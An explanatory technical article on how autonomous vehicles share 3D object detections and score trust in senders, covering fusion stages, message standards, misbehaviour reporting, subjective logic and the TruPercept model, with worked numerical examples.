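# Trust modelling for cooperative perception in autonomous vehicles: how untrusted shared detections affect 3D object detection

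## How vehicles share detections and how 3D detection is scored

Cooperative perception, also called collaborative or collective perception, combines what several vehicles or roadside sensors perceive so that each vehicle can react to things its own sensors cannot detect. In the usual example, a car is about to pass a parked truck when a pedestrian walks into the road from behind it. The truck hides the pedestrian from the car's sensors. A second car, coming the other way, can detect the pedestrian, and if it broadcasts what it detects, the first car can brake in time. Hurl, Cohen and colleagues (2019) staged this scene with synthetic data in *TruPercept* to test the first model that combined trust scoring with 3D object detection. Engineers describe the system from the point of view of the car that receives the reports, which they call the ego vehicle. The oncoming car is a sender.

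Older car-to-car messages would not reveal the pedestrian in this scene, who carries no radio, because they contain only the sender's own position, speed and heading. More than 2 million vehicles sold in Europe have the radio for these messages, according to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026), but most pedestrians and cyclists will stay unconnected. Shared detections cover people without radios. They are also useful while few vehicles have the equipment, since one sender can report everything around it. A roadside camera can do the same at a junction. US junctions account for roughly a quarter of road deaths and half of road injuries each year, according to federal figures cited in *Intersection Safety via Infrastructure Sensor-Sharing* (2024), a report from 5GAA, an industry association for connected cars.

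Hurl and colleagues expected shared detections to help even with objects that the ego vehicle can partly detect on its own. Another vehicle may be closer or have a less obstructed view, and several detectors together may make fewer errors than one.

### From laser points to boxes

Most systems in this literature use LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud. The cloud is dense on nearby surfaces, sparse on distant ones, and empty behind objects that block the laser, such as a truck.

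A neural network called the detector turns the point cloud into a list of objects. In TruPercept, each object has a class (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), a 3D box (defined by its position in three coordinates, width, height, length and heading) and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score is how confident the detector is that the box holds a real object. Some detectors output scores close to probabilities, while others output a looser measure of confidence, so 0.9 from one make of car may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

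### Early, intermediate and late fusion

A sender can share its data before, during or after this processing. The stage it chooses determines how much radio capacity it needs and what the receiver can check.

In early fusion, the sender transmits its raw point cloud, and the ego vehicle adds it to its own cloud before running the detector. This keeps the most geometric detail but needs a lot of bandwidth. For example, ten scans a second of 100,000 points each, with every point stored as four 4-byte numbers, come to 128 megabits per second from one vehicle. The first standard radio for cars, which is still the basis of Europe's system, offers 3 to 27 megabits per second on a channel that all nearby vehicles share. Because the receiver gets the raw measurements, it can check whether a laser beam from the sender's position could have reached those points, though Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026),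 in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, note that fabricated point clouds can obey the same physical constraints.

In intermediate fusion, the sender runs the first part of its network and transmits the resulting feature map, typically a top-down grid of the ground with a list of numbers for each cell. Whether this option falls midway in bandwidth, as people often say, depends on compression. A grid of 100 by 250 cells with 64 four-byte numbers per cell takes 6.4 megabytes, four times the raw scan in the example above, so practical systems compress the map or send only the useful parts. The numbers have no direct physical meaning, but a receiver can compare them with its own features where the two views overlap, or run the rest of the network on one sender's features alone and inspect the resulting boxes. SABER, the trust estimator in *Don't Let One Lie Survive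 A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the second method.

Late fusion shares only the finished boxes, and Todisco and colleagues give byte counts from which its bandwidth can be calculated. Each object takes 13 bytes in the European format, and a message with 30 objects, headers and a short security digest takes 527 bytes. Ten such messages a second, one of them carrying the full security certificate and a description of the sensors, take about 43 kilobits per second, roughly one three-thousandth of what the raw scans need. Late fusion also works between cars with different detectors. The receiver can read every box and compare it with its own boxes and laser points, but it cannot see the sender's evidence for the box and depends on the quality of the sender's detector.

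### The two message formats

The two main standards for sharing objects both carry finished detections, so late fusion is the natural choice for cars from different makers. In Europe, *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines the Collective Perception Message (CPM). In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022) defines the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM).

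| | CPM | SDSM |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | identifier, reference position, orientation of the vehicle | equipment type (roadside unit, vehicle or other road user), reference position |
| Time | reference time, plus a time offset for each object | time at which the sender generated the message |
| Each object | identifier and position | type, position, speed, heading |
| Optional for each object | velocity, acceleration, box angles, dimensions, class, age, perception quality, list of sensors that detected it | acceleration; for vehicles also pitch, roll and yaw, rate of turn, and height |
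| Accuracy | a 95% confidence value for each part of the object's position and motion | confidence values for position, speed and heading |

Senders digitally sign both kinds of message. The signature lets a receiver confirm that an authorised device sent a bounding box, but not that the box contains a real object.

The CPM's nearest equivalent to a detection score is the perception quality, an integer from 0 to 15 that the sender calculates from three ratings: how consistently its sensors have detected the object, how confident the detector was, and how long the object has been known. For example, if the sender has detected a pedestrian without a gap for half a second at a confidence of 0.8, the ratings are 15, 12 and 5. Their average is 10.7, which the sender rounds down to 10. All the inputs come from the sender's own system, and a receiver cannot recompute them. The American format, the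 SDSM, has a related weakness, and 5GAA recommended that SAE develop standard ways of calculating its accuracy and confidence values.

A CPM can also describe the sender's sensors, including the area each one covers. A receiver can use these areas and the reported boxes to work out which places were hidden from the sender. This matters when an object is missing from a message, because the sender's sensors may have detected nothing there or may have had no view of that spot.

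A missing box can also mean that the sender left the object out to save radio capacity. A sender makes a CPM every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Under ETSI's recommended settings, it includes a vehicle again only when that vehicle has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second, turned by at least 4 degrees, or been left out for a full second. Under a draft revision from early 2026, senders rank objects by their value to others and add them to the message until the available capacity runs out. Todisco and colleagues simulated such a rule on a congested highway with a cap of 400 bytes, which leaves room for about 20 objects. A receiver therefore has to store earlier messages before it treats a missing box as evidence against the sender.

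### Late fusion, step by step

**Aligning coordinates.** The ego vehicle first converts every received box into its own coordinate frame. In this example, the ego vehicle is at the origin, with the first coordinate pointing forward and the second to the left. The oncoming car is at (40, 3.5) in metres, facing the opposite way. Its detector places the pedestrian 25 metres ahead of it and 6 metres to its left. Rotating that offset by 180 degrees gives (−25, −6), and adding the oncoming car's position gives (15, −2.5), so the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 2.5 metres to its right.

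If the sender misjudges its own heading by even one degree, the reported position of the pedestrian, who is about 26 metres from the sender, shifts by roughly 0.45 metres. Delay also causes position errors, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Receivers therefore use the time stamp and reported velocity to estimate where each object is now and move its box there. Hurl and colleagues set delay and misalignment aside in TruPercept, so its results don't account for these errors.

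Next, the ego vehicle has to decide which boxes describe the same object. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they jointly cover. For example, two boxes for one car might each be 4 metres long, 2 wide and 1.5 high, giving each a volume of 12 cubic metres. If one is a metre further forward than the other, they share 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 cubic metres and jointly cover 12 + 12 − 9 = 15, so the IoU is 9/15, or 0.6.

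A match requires an IoU above a threshold, commonly 0.5 or 0.7. This pair would match at 0.5 but not at 0.7. Pedestrian boxes are smaller, so a given position error lowers their IoU much more. Two boxes 0.6 metres wide and offset sideways by 0.45 metres have an IoU of only 0.14. If an honest sender has a one-degree heading error, its box for a real pedestrian can therefore fail to match the box from a vehicle that sees the same pedestrian clearly.

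TruPercept also requires matched boxes to have the same class. It pairs each received box with the ego vehicle's box with which it has the highest IoU, and matches each ego box to at most one box from each sender.

The ego vehicle then merges each group of matching boxes into one, either by keeping the box with the highest score or by averaging the boxes. A received box that matches nothing can enter the list as a new object. The hidden pedestrian is added this way, and an object that a sender invented would be too.

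**Rescoring.** Finally, each merged box needs a score. The simplest rule copies the sender's score, so a malicious sender can give a false box a high score. Other rules raise the score when several vehicles report the object and lower it when a vehicle with a good view of the location does not. Trust scores are used mainly at this step, to weight each vehicle's contribution. The ego vehicle has no measurements of areas its sensors can't see, such as the road behind a truck, so it is least able to check the reports that would help it most.

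Many systems also link the boxes for the same object across successive frames into a track. A track supplies the object's speed and direction and bridges short gaps in detection. For example, Liu and colleagues' SABER paper cites a tracker running at 30 frames per second that deletes an established track only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds. Tracks also give trust models a history, which is useful because most honest errors are brief.

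### Average precision

Researchers measure whether sharing helped by comparing the fused boxes with the true positions of all objects. A box that matches a real object closely enough, again by IoU, is a true positive. A box that matches none is a false positive, and a real object without a matching box is a miss. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the system found.

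Precision and recall both depend on the minimum score the system accepts. Average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing that minimum. It ranks all boxes of a class by score, computes precision and recall at each step down the list, and averages the precision over all levels of recall.

Suppose the ego vehicle detects three of the four pedestrians on a street, with no false boxes. Precision is 100% up to a recall of 75%, and the missed pedestrian contributes nothing, so AP is 75%. If the oncoming car honestly reports the fourth pedestrian, AP rises to 100%. Suppose another sender then adds one false pedestrian with a score of 0.97.

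| Rank | Score | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | false | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | true | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.88 | true | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.81 | true | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.74 | true (the hidden pedestrian) | 80% | 100% |

Averaging the precision at each of the four true pedestrians gives an AP of 68%. The one false box lowered AP by more than the honest report raised it, so the ego vehicle would have scored higher alone, at 75%. This result depends on the formula. Many benchmarks smooth the curve by replacing each precision with the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall, and the same list then scores 80%. With a second false box at the top, AP falls to 52.5% without smoothing and 67% with it, both below the 75% the ego vehicle scores alone.

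AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a trust model cuts the false box's score from 0.97 to 0.40, the box drops to the bottom of the list and AP returns to 100%, although the box is still there. AP also doesn't depend on where a false box lies, so a phantom pedestrian on a distant pavement lowers AP as much as one directly in front of the car.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and ROC-AUC

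A defence that labels senders needs separate measures. Its detection rate is the share of malicious senders that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest senders that it flags. Papers often call the false alarm rate the false positive rate, but it is unrelated to the false boxes counted in AP. The same definitions apply to defences that judge single reports instead of senders.

Most defences give each sender a trust score and flag those below a threshold. Say two malicious senders have scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and four honest ones have 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 flags one of the two malicious senders and one of the four honest ones, so the detection rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 increases the detection rate to 100% and leaves the false alarm rate at 25%.

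The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sender has a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. The example has eight such pairs, and the malicious sender scores lower in seven, so ROC-AUC is 0.875. Perfect separation gives an ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

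A vehicle on the road has to pick one threshold, and a high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a good one. The problem is worse when malicious senders are rare. If one sender in a thousand is malicious, a defence with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags about fifty honest senders for every malicious one. One of those fifty may be the only vehicle with a view behind the truck, and the ego vehicle loses the pedestrian again if it discards that vehicle's report.

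## Why a signed message can still be false, and what trust means here

A digital signature can verify that a certified device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reported object exists. All three must be true before the ego vehicle relies on a received bounding box.

### Certificates and pseudonyms

A vehicle signs a message using a private key that no other device holds. Receivers check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. A certificate ties the public key to an authorised device. The authority that issued the certificate has its own certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a root authority that the receiver already trusts. This system is called a public key infrastructure. The European Commission publishes Europe's list of trusted root authorities.

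Anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow a car that signed every message with the same key. Vehicles therefore hold two kinds of certificate, according to ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems. A long-term enrolment credential proves that the device is legitimate, and the vehicle uses it to request short-lived certificates for signing its broadcasts. These are called authorization tickets in Europe and pseudonym certificates in North America. They work as pseudonyms, because a receiver learns that the sender is authorised but not which car it is. When the car changes certificates, the receiver can't easily link its new messages to its old ones. Both regions build on IEEE 1609.2, a standard for secure vehicle messages whose 2022 edition underlies ETSI's current specifications.

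A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Manufacturers in Europe currently declare their own equipment compliant, and the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper on Trustworthiness in Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)* (2025) warns that some may do so falsely. The consortium, an association of vehicle makers and suppliers, wants independent certification instead. In January 2026 it finalised the *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS station*, a set of security requirements that an outside laboratory can use to evaluate a vehicle's unit.

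Criticism of the root list is more recent. In *All Cars Are Broadcasting* (2026), a talk that the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club released in November, Q Misell offered to show listeners how to get their own root authority onto the EU list. Whoever controls a listed root can certify any device, so an easy route onto the list would defeat even the check on who sent a message. The EU keeps several lists, and the effect on the road depends on which one is open. The list labelled L0 is mainly for tests and pilots, according to *C-ITS* (2021) by the software company TeskaLabs. Deployed systems rely on L1 and L2, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium.

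### The insider

Even a perfectly run certificate system does not stop an insider, a sender that holds valid keys and reports falsehoods. The insider's message passes both checks because its signature is genuine and it arrives intact. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) considers insiders who add objects that do not exist, remove real ones or move them. The most dangerous false objects move plausibly from frame to frame, because ordinary tracking software filters out those that don't.

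An attacker may not need the signing keys. If someone deceives an honest car's sensors, the car signs the false detection like any other. A car can also sign false detections without an attacker, for example when it misjudges its own heading by a degree and shifts every box it sends. ETSI's definition of misbehaviour covers all these cases. *Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a misbehaving station as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether on purpose or not.

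### Detecting and reporting false messages

Since the signature can't expose an insider, the receiver has to check the message's content. ETSI groups the possible checks by what the receiver compares the message with. The receiver can look for impossible values in the message itself, contradictions with the same sender's earlier messages, or conflicts with its map, such as a car driving through a building. It can also compare the message with its own sensor data or with messages from other senders. Only these last two checks can expose an insider who sends a consistent, plausible box for a pedestrian who isn't there, and the receiver's own sensors can't check the box if a truck blocks their view.

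A vehicle that detects misbehaviour can report it to a central body, the Misbehaviour Authority, and must attach the suspicious message as evidence. The authority investigates and can have the sender's certificate revoked. None of this happens in real time, and the report may wait until the car connects to home Wi-Fi or visits a garage. Reporting can eventually remove a bad sender from the network, but the ego vehicle has to decide by itself whether to brake, before the authority reaches a decision.

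The January 2026 version of the standard also includes report formats for hazard warnings and for messages in which vehicles describe their own state, but none designed for the Collective Perception Message, which carries shared detections. ETSI had known about the problem of false collective perception messages since at least 2020, when its *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* devoted an annex to them.

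Su, Jin and Song, in *Assessing Trustworthiness of V2X Messages* (2024), tested a simple defence against false messages. They simulated three cars in the French town of Vandœuvre-lès-Nancy, one of which reported a "ghost" vehicle once a second for 30 seconds. Each car could perceive everything within 150 metres. If a reported object was within that range and the receiver did not detect it, the receiver deleted the object and broadcast a misbehaviour report. If the object was beyond that range, the receiver deleted it only after at least two such reports.

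Over ten runs, the two honest cars produced the following numbers of reports for each kind of ghost.

| Position of the ghost | Reports per run |
|---|---|
| Fixed point on the map | 33 |
| Fixed distance and direction from the attacker | 39 |
| Random point within the attacker's range | 22 to 31 |
| Random point anywhere on the map | 7 to 18 |

These counts are not detection rates, because both honest cars can report the same ghost. In this case, 30 false messages led to 39 reports. The honest cars caught a ghost only when it appeared inside one of their circles. Ghosts scattered over the whole map mostly appeared where neither car could check.

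The circle is the weak point of this defence. In the scene with the parked truck, the pedestrian is about 15 metres from the ego vehicle, well inside the 150-metre circle, but the ego vehicle detects nobody there. Under this rule, it would delete a real pedestrian and accuse the honest car that reported one. Hallyburton and Pajic criticise fixed circles for this reason and instead trace the laser beams to work out which areas the sensor can see. Su and colleagues also assume that nobody can fake a misbehaviour report. If reports could be faked, two false ones would be enough to erase a real object outside the receiver's range.

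A sender can also mislead by omitting an object. Zhang, Nashashibi and Ben-Jemaa (2022) simulated a junction where a building blocks the ego vehicle's view. One sender leaves a car out of its messages while two others report it, and the ego vehicle cannot see for itself which report is correct. Zhang and colleagues resolve the conflict by combining the senders' opinions, which works as long as dishonest senders do not outnumber or outweigh honest ones.

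### Reputation without a lasting identity

Pseudonyms are designed to prevent lasting identities, so the ego vehicle can't keep a long-term record of which senders have lied. Once a sender changes its pseudonym, the ego vehicle can't recognise it as the car that reported a nonexistent object a minute ago. An honest car also loses its good record when it changes pseudonyms. If a vehicle can use several pseudonyms at once, one attacker may pose as several vehicles.

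Su and colleagues respond by giving new senders little trust at first. For messages in which a car reports its own position, they calculate one score for how recent the sender's messages are and another for how many it has sent. The trust score is the square root of their product. With the paper's example settings and one message a second, the trust score is 0.125 after the first message, 0.70 after the fifth and 0.94 after the thirtieth. A liar who takes a new identity therefore starts again with a low score.

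So does every honest car that changes its pseudonym, and an oncoming car may be in radio range for only a few seconds. The score also does not depend on what the messages contain, so a sender that transmits false messages on time for half a minute reaches 0.94, just as an honest sender would.

A central authority could in principle keep longer records, but ETSI requires misbehaviour reports to be designed so that the authority cannot link the pseudonyms of the reporting or the reported car to its long-term identity. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, has proposed that a roadside computing service collect misbehaviour reports and send vehicles a trust level for each nearby sender. This would warn cars that have never met the sender, but the service would also lose track of a sender that changed its pseudonym unless it could link the old one to the new one. The CAR 2 CAR Communication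 Consortium lists the conflict between traceability and anonymity as an open gap. For now, the ego vehicle has to judge a sender mostly on what it can observe during one encounter.

### Trusted, distrusted and untrusted

Models in this field use "trust" more broadly than everyday speech, where it partly means believing that someone means well. Hallyburton and Pajic treat trust as a mixture of competence and integrity, where integrity means honesty rather than the cryptographic sense of an unaltered message. A malicious car and an honest car with a badly aligned sensor can therefore both end up with low trust. This works for the ego vehicle, which needs to know whether to rely on a bounding box, not why the box is wrong. Low trust is less suitable as a basis for punishment, since the honest car needs a repair and the malicious one needs its certificate revoked.

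Trust can apply to a sender or to an object. In Hallyburton and Pajic's model, trust in a sender measures how well its information agrees with physical laws and with other trusted senders. Trust in an object measures how strongly the system believes that the object exists and is where the track places it. Both run from 0 to 1. The definition for senders is partly circular, because the system also has to estimate the trust of the other senders it relies on. A group of senders that confirm one another's false reports can exploit this.

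Hallyburton and Pajic also distinguish distrusted senders from untrusted ones. A sender is distrusted when there is evidence against it, for example because it keeps reporting cars where the ego vehicle can see an empty road. A sender that has just arrived is untrusted, because there is no evidence either way. A single trust score does not capture this difference, since a score of 0.5 could belong to a new sender or to one that has been right and wrong equally often over hundreds of reports.

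### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, keeps the two cases apart by using three numbers. Belief is the weight of evidence for a statement, disbelief is the weight of evidence against it, and uncertainty is what remains for lack of evidence. They always add up to 1. If *r* pieces of evidence support the statement and *s* contradict it, the usual formulas are

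belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The constant 2 determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. Suppose the ego vehicle can check three of a sender's boxes and finds that two match its own detections and one doesn't. The vehicle's opinion that the sender is reliable is then (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If it needs a single number, it can add half of the uncertainty to the belief to get the projected probability, 0.6. Using half assumes that, before any evidence, a sender is as likely to be reliable as not, and a system could choose another value.

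| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrusted) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 19 for, 19 against | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 18 against (distrusted) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The stranger and the erratic sender both have a projected probability of 0.5, but the stranger's uncertainty is 1 and the erratic sender's is 0.05. More observation would help in judging the stranger but add little for the erratic sender. Some models represent the same information as a probability distribution over trust instead of three numbers.

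### How much trust is enough

A car can use a trust score to decide what to do only after someone has set how much trust the action requires. In 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), the receiving car calculates an actual trustworthiness level from its evidence while driving. The manufacturer sets the required level in advance, with a minimum for belief and maximums for disbelief and uncertainty. The paper's main example is a car that may brake automatically because the car ahead has reported an emergency stop.

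The required level comes from a risk assessment. In the example, the worst relevant risk is at level 3 of 5. From a baseline of 0.2, each level above the lowest adds 0.16, so the minimum belief is 0.2 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.52. For disbelief, engineers rate the harm that false data could do and weight it by type, with safety counting for 50%, operation for 30% and cost for 20%. The total is 0.825, so the maximum disbelief is 1 − 0.825 = 0.175. The maximum uncertainty is 0.4, a strict limit because the example assumes that the car cannot detect an attack.

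To find the actual level, the receiving car first runs three checks on the other car, covering transmission errors, network disruption and software isolation. If two succeed and one fails, the formulas above give a direct opinion of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The other car also has an opinion of its own position sensor, which the example sets at complete belief. The receiving car discounts this opinion according to its trust in the other car. One successful software check puts that trust at (0.33, 0, 0.67), a projected probability of about 0.66, so the discounted opinion is (0.66, 0, 0.34). The receiving car then fuses this with its direct opinion of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) by pooling the evidence behind both, which gives (0.66, 0.11, 0.23). All three numbers are within the limits, so the car may brake.

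| Checks on the sender | Actual level | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | yes |
| Two succeed, one fails | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | yes |
| One succeeds, two fail | (0.43, 0.2, 0.37) | no |
| All three fail | (0.33, 0.3, 0.37) | no |

The published figures are inconsistent because the upper two come from pooling evidence, while the lower two are averages of the two opinions. With pooling, a sender that fails two checks would have a belief of 0.55, which is above the minimum, so it would fail only on disbelief. The verdicts here are the same under both methods, but the choice of method could easily change the verdict in a closer case.

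The choice of limits matters more. For received messages, 5GAA derives a much looser requirement, with belief of at least 0.4, disbelief of at most 0.7 and uncertainty of at most 0.6. The sender that failed two of three checks would meet it. 5GAA justifies the looser limits by arguing that the ego vehicle depends mainly on its own sensors. That is reasonable for a car braking directly ahead, but not for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, because the ego vehicle then has only the shared detection to rely on.

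The example also uses a narrow range of evidence. 5GAA distinguishes whether the sensor's data is intact from whether it is accurate, and works through only the first. Every check concerns the sender's software and communications, so a car with sound software and a spoofed sensor would pass them all. A malicious car could also report complete belief in its own sensor as easily as an honest one. To judge a shared detection, the ego vehicle needs evidence about the object itself, starting with whether others with a view of that spot detected something there.

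## Scoring a reported object and its sender: the TruPercept model

TruPercept gathers that evidence by having each vehicle check the boxes it receives against its own sensor data. Hurl and colleagues use the results to score each reported object and also the vehicle that reported it. The fullest account of the method is Hurl's thesis, *Local and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Perception from Synthetic Datasets* (2019). Each cycle has four steps:

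1. Every vehicle runs its detector and broadcasts its boxes.
2. Every vehicle evaluates the boxes it receives. It broadcasts each evaluation together with a number for how well it could see the place in question.
3. The ego vehicle combines the boxes and evaluations into a final list of objects.
4. A central server collects the evaluations, updates each vehicle's trust score and periodically broadcasts the scores.

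The second broadcast adds delay. Perception on the University of Waterloo's test car takes less than 100 milliseconds, and Hurl suggests processing shared detections at a lower rate than the car's own detections if the exchange takes too long. The second broadcast would also need a new message, since neither the CPM nor the SDSM has a field for evaluations of another vehicle's boxes.

### Evaluating a received box

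A vehicle evaluates only boxes inside the area that its own detector covers. AVOD, the detector used in these experiments, covers a 90-degree field of view up to 70 metres ahead. For each box in that area, the vehicle looks for one of its own with the same class and an IoU above 0.1, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.5 or 0.7. The two pedestrian boxes in the earlier example, offset by 0.45 metres and with an IoU of 0.14, would match.

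If the boxes match, the evaluation is the score the evaluating vehicle's detector gave its own box. If nothing matches, the evaluation is 0 or −1, depending on the version of the model.

A match can therefore still be weak support. If the evaluating vehicle detects the same pedestrian with a score of only 0.3, the evaluation is 0.3.

### Visibility

A missing match is evidence against an object only if the evaluating vehicle could have seen it. TruPercept therefore weights each evaluation by visibility, which it estimates from the number of laser points *n* that fall inside the received box:

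visibility = min(1, max(0, *n* − *lower limit*) / (*upper limit* − *lower limit*))

In the experiments, the lower limit is 0 points and the upper limit is 100 for cars and 40 for pedestrians, who are smaller. Twenty points therefore give a visibility of 0.2 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. The box of the pedestrian behind the truck contains no points, so its visibility is 0 and the ego vehicle's failure to find a match has no weight.

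Counting points is a rough way to measure visibility, because a point counts no matter what the laser hit. If a position error makes the pedestrian's box overlap the side of the truck, the box will include points from the truck. These points raise the visibility score, so the missing match becomes strong evidence against a pedestrian who is really there. Hurl suggests replacing the formula with a statistical model of how likely the detector is to find an object, given its class, its distance and the number of points.

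Each vehicle also calculates and broadcasts its own visibility, so a malicious sender can claim a perfect view of an object that does not exist.

### False objects in open air

A reported box can contain no laser points because the object is hidden from the ego vehicle or because there is no object. Suppose a malicious sender reports a car floating half a metre above an empty road. The box contains no points, so its visibility is 0, the same as for the pedestrian behind the truck. But the ego vehicle has a clear view of this spot and can detect that nothing is there.

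TruPercept separates the two cases with a plausibility check based on where the laser pulses stopped. The ego vehicle takes a narrow pyramid of space running from its sensor towards the centre of the reported box. Around that centre, the pyramid extends up, down, left and right by a quarter of the box's width or length, whichever is smaller. Its cross-section there is 1 metre square for a car 2 metres wide, and 30 centimetres square for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide.

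The ego vehicle then counts the laser points inside the pyramid. If more than 10% of them are closer than the centre of the box, the object is plausible, because the laser hit either the object or something in front of it. Otherwise the object is implausible, because the pulses passed through the place where it should be. The report of the pedestrian behind the truck passes this test because all the points are on the truck, while the report of the floating car fails because all the points are on a building farther down the road.

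Hurl chose a limit as low as 10% to allow for small position errors in reports of real objects. If the reported position is slightly off, the pyramid may pass between a walking pedestrian's arm and body and contain mostly background.

The check can run at two stages. During evaluation, a failed check sets visibility to 1 and the evaluation to the unmatched value, so the ego vehicle's "no match" gets full weight. After fusion, a failed check deletes the object.

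The check works only if something behind the box reflects the laser. Against open sky, the pyramid may contain no points, so the 10% rule can't be applied. More seriously, a false pedestrian behind the truck passes the check just as a real one does.

### From evaluations to trust

The server first calculates trust in each box from the evaluations of every vehicle that received it, excluding the sender:

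detection trust = sum of (visibility × evaluation) / sum of visibility

This formula does not include the trustworthiness of the evaluating vehicles, so a dishonest vehicle's evaluation counts as much as an honest one's if both claim the same visibility. Hurl leaves for future work the question of how malicious vehicles could exploit this.

The formula is also undefined when no other vehicle could see the place, because it then divides zero by zero. If the server leaves such boxes out, a sender that reports false boxes only in places no other vehicle can see never loses trust.

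The server next combines the results for all the boxes a vehicle has recently sent:

sender trust = sum of (score × detection trust) / sum of scores

Here the score is the sender's own confidence in the box, so a confident mistake brings a larger penalty than a tentative one. This protects honest vehicles that report uncertain detections and heavily penalizes a false box with a score of 1. A malicious sender can reduce the penalty by lowering the score, but this also reduces the false box's influence.

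"Recently" means within a freshness window, which was 50 frames in the constructed test. Without a window, a sender could build up a long record of true reports and then lie for some time with little effect on its trust score. For example, suppose a sender's boxes in each frame have scores totalling 1.9 and would give it a trust score of 0.85. After 1,000 honest frames, it adds one false box with a score of 1 to each of the next 50 frames. If the false boxes have a detection trust of 0, the sender's trust score falls to 0.83 when calculated over the whole record, but to 0.56 when calculated over the latest 50 frames.

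### Two ways to combine reports

To calculate an object's final score, the ego vehicle uses its own evaluation and those of the other vehicles, including the vehicle that reported the object. Each evaluation now has two weights, visibility and the trust score of the vehicle that made it. The ego vehicle gives itself a trust score of 1, or more if the designer wants to favour its own detections. One version of TruPercept takes a weighted average, with 0 as the value for "no match":

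averaged score = sum of (visibility × trust × evaluation) / sum of (visibility × trust)

Another version adds the terms without dividing, uses −1 for "no match", and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

additive score = sum of (visibility × trust × evaluation)

For example, the ego vehicle, which has a trust score of 1, has a poor view of an object, with a visibility of 0.3, and gives it a detection score of 0.3. A nearby car with a trust score of 0.8 has a full view, with a visibility of 1, and gives the object a detection score of 0.9. The additive score is 0.3 × 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dividing this by the total weight, 1.1, gives an averaged score of 0.74.

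Unlike an average, the additive rule accounts for how many vehicles detected the object. It also makes a high score easier to reach. If two senders with trust scores of 0.5 both report an object with full confidence, its score reaches 1 unless a vehicle with a view of the reported location contradicts them.

Hurl and colleagues call the averaging version TruPercept 1 and the additive version TruPercept 2. The more cautious TruPercept 3 relies mainly on the ego vehicle's own detections. It adds an unmatched object from TruPercept 2 only if the ego vehicle has little view of the object's location and the object passes the plausibility check. The published threshold for the first condition is a visibility below 10, but visibility cannot exceed 1, so this presumably means fewer than ten laser points.

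### A worked example

Hurl works through an example with three vehicles. The ego vehicle is passing a parked truck that hides a pedestrian. A near car, directly in front of the ego vehicle, reports itself, the pedestrian and one object that does not exist. A far car detects the near car and the pedestrian but has no view of the place where the false object is supposed to be. Several results in the thesis's tables do not follow from its formulas, so the figures below are recalculated from these inputs:

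| Evaluating vehicle | Near car | Hidden pedestrian | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 0.9, visibility 1 | no match, visibility 0 | no match, visibility 0.3 |
| Near car | 1, visibility 1 | 0.9, visibility 1 | 1, visibility 1 |
| Far car | 0.9, visibility 1 | 0.8, visibility 1 | no match, visibility 0 |

The ego vehicle's trust score is 1, and the other two cars start at 0.5. The ego vehicle has a visibility of 0 for the pedestrian, so its score is left out of the calculation. The other two cars contribute 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. Their total weight is 1, so both rules give 0.85, but the thesis lists 0.9 for the average.

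For the false object, the near car contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under the averaging rule, the ego vehicle adds nothing to the sum but 0.3 to the total weight, which gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Under the additive rule, the ego vehicle subtracts 0.3, which leaves 0.2.

If the ego vehicle runs the plausibility check during evaluation, its visibility rises to 1. The average falls to 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, and the additive score falls to −0.5, which the limit raises to 0. The thesis gives 0 for both rules, but the average reaches 0 only if the ego vehicle also runs the check after fusion and deletes the object.

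| Final score | Averaging | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Near car | 0.925 | 1 |
| Hidden pedestrian | 0.85 | 0.85 |
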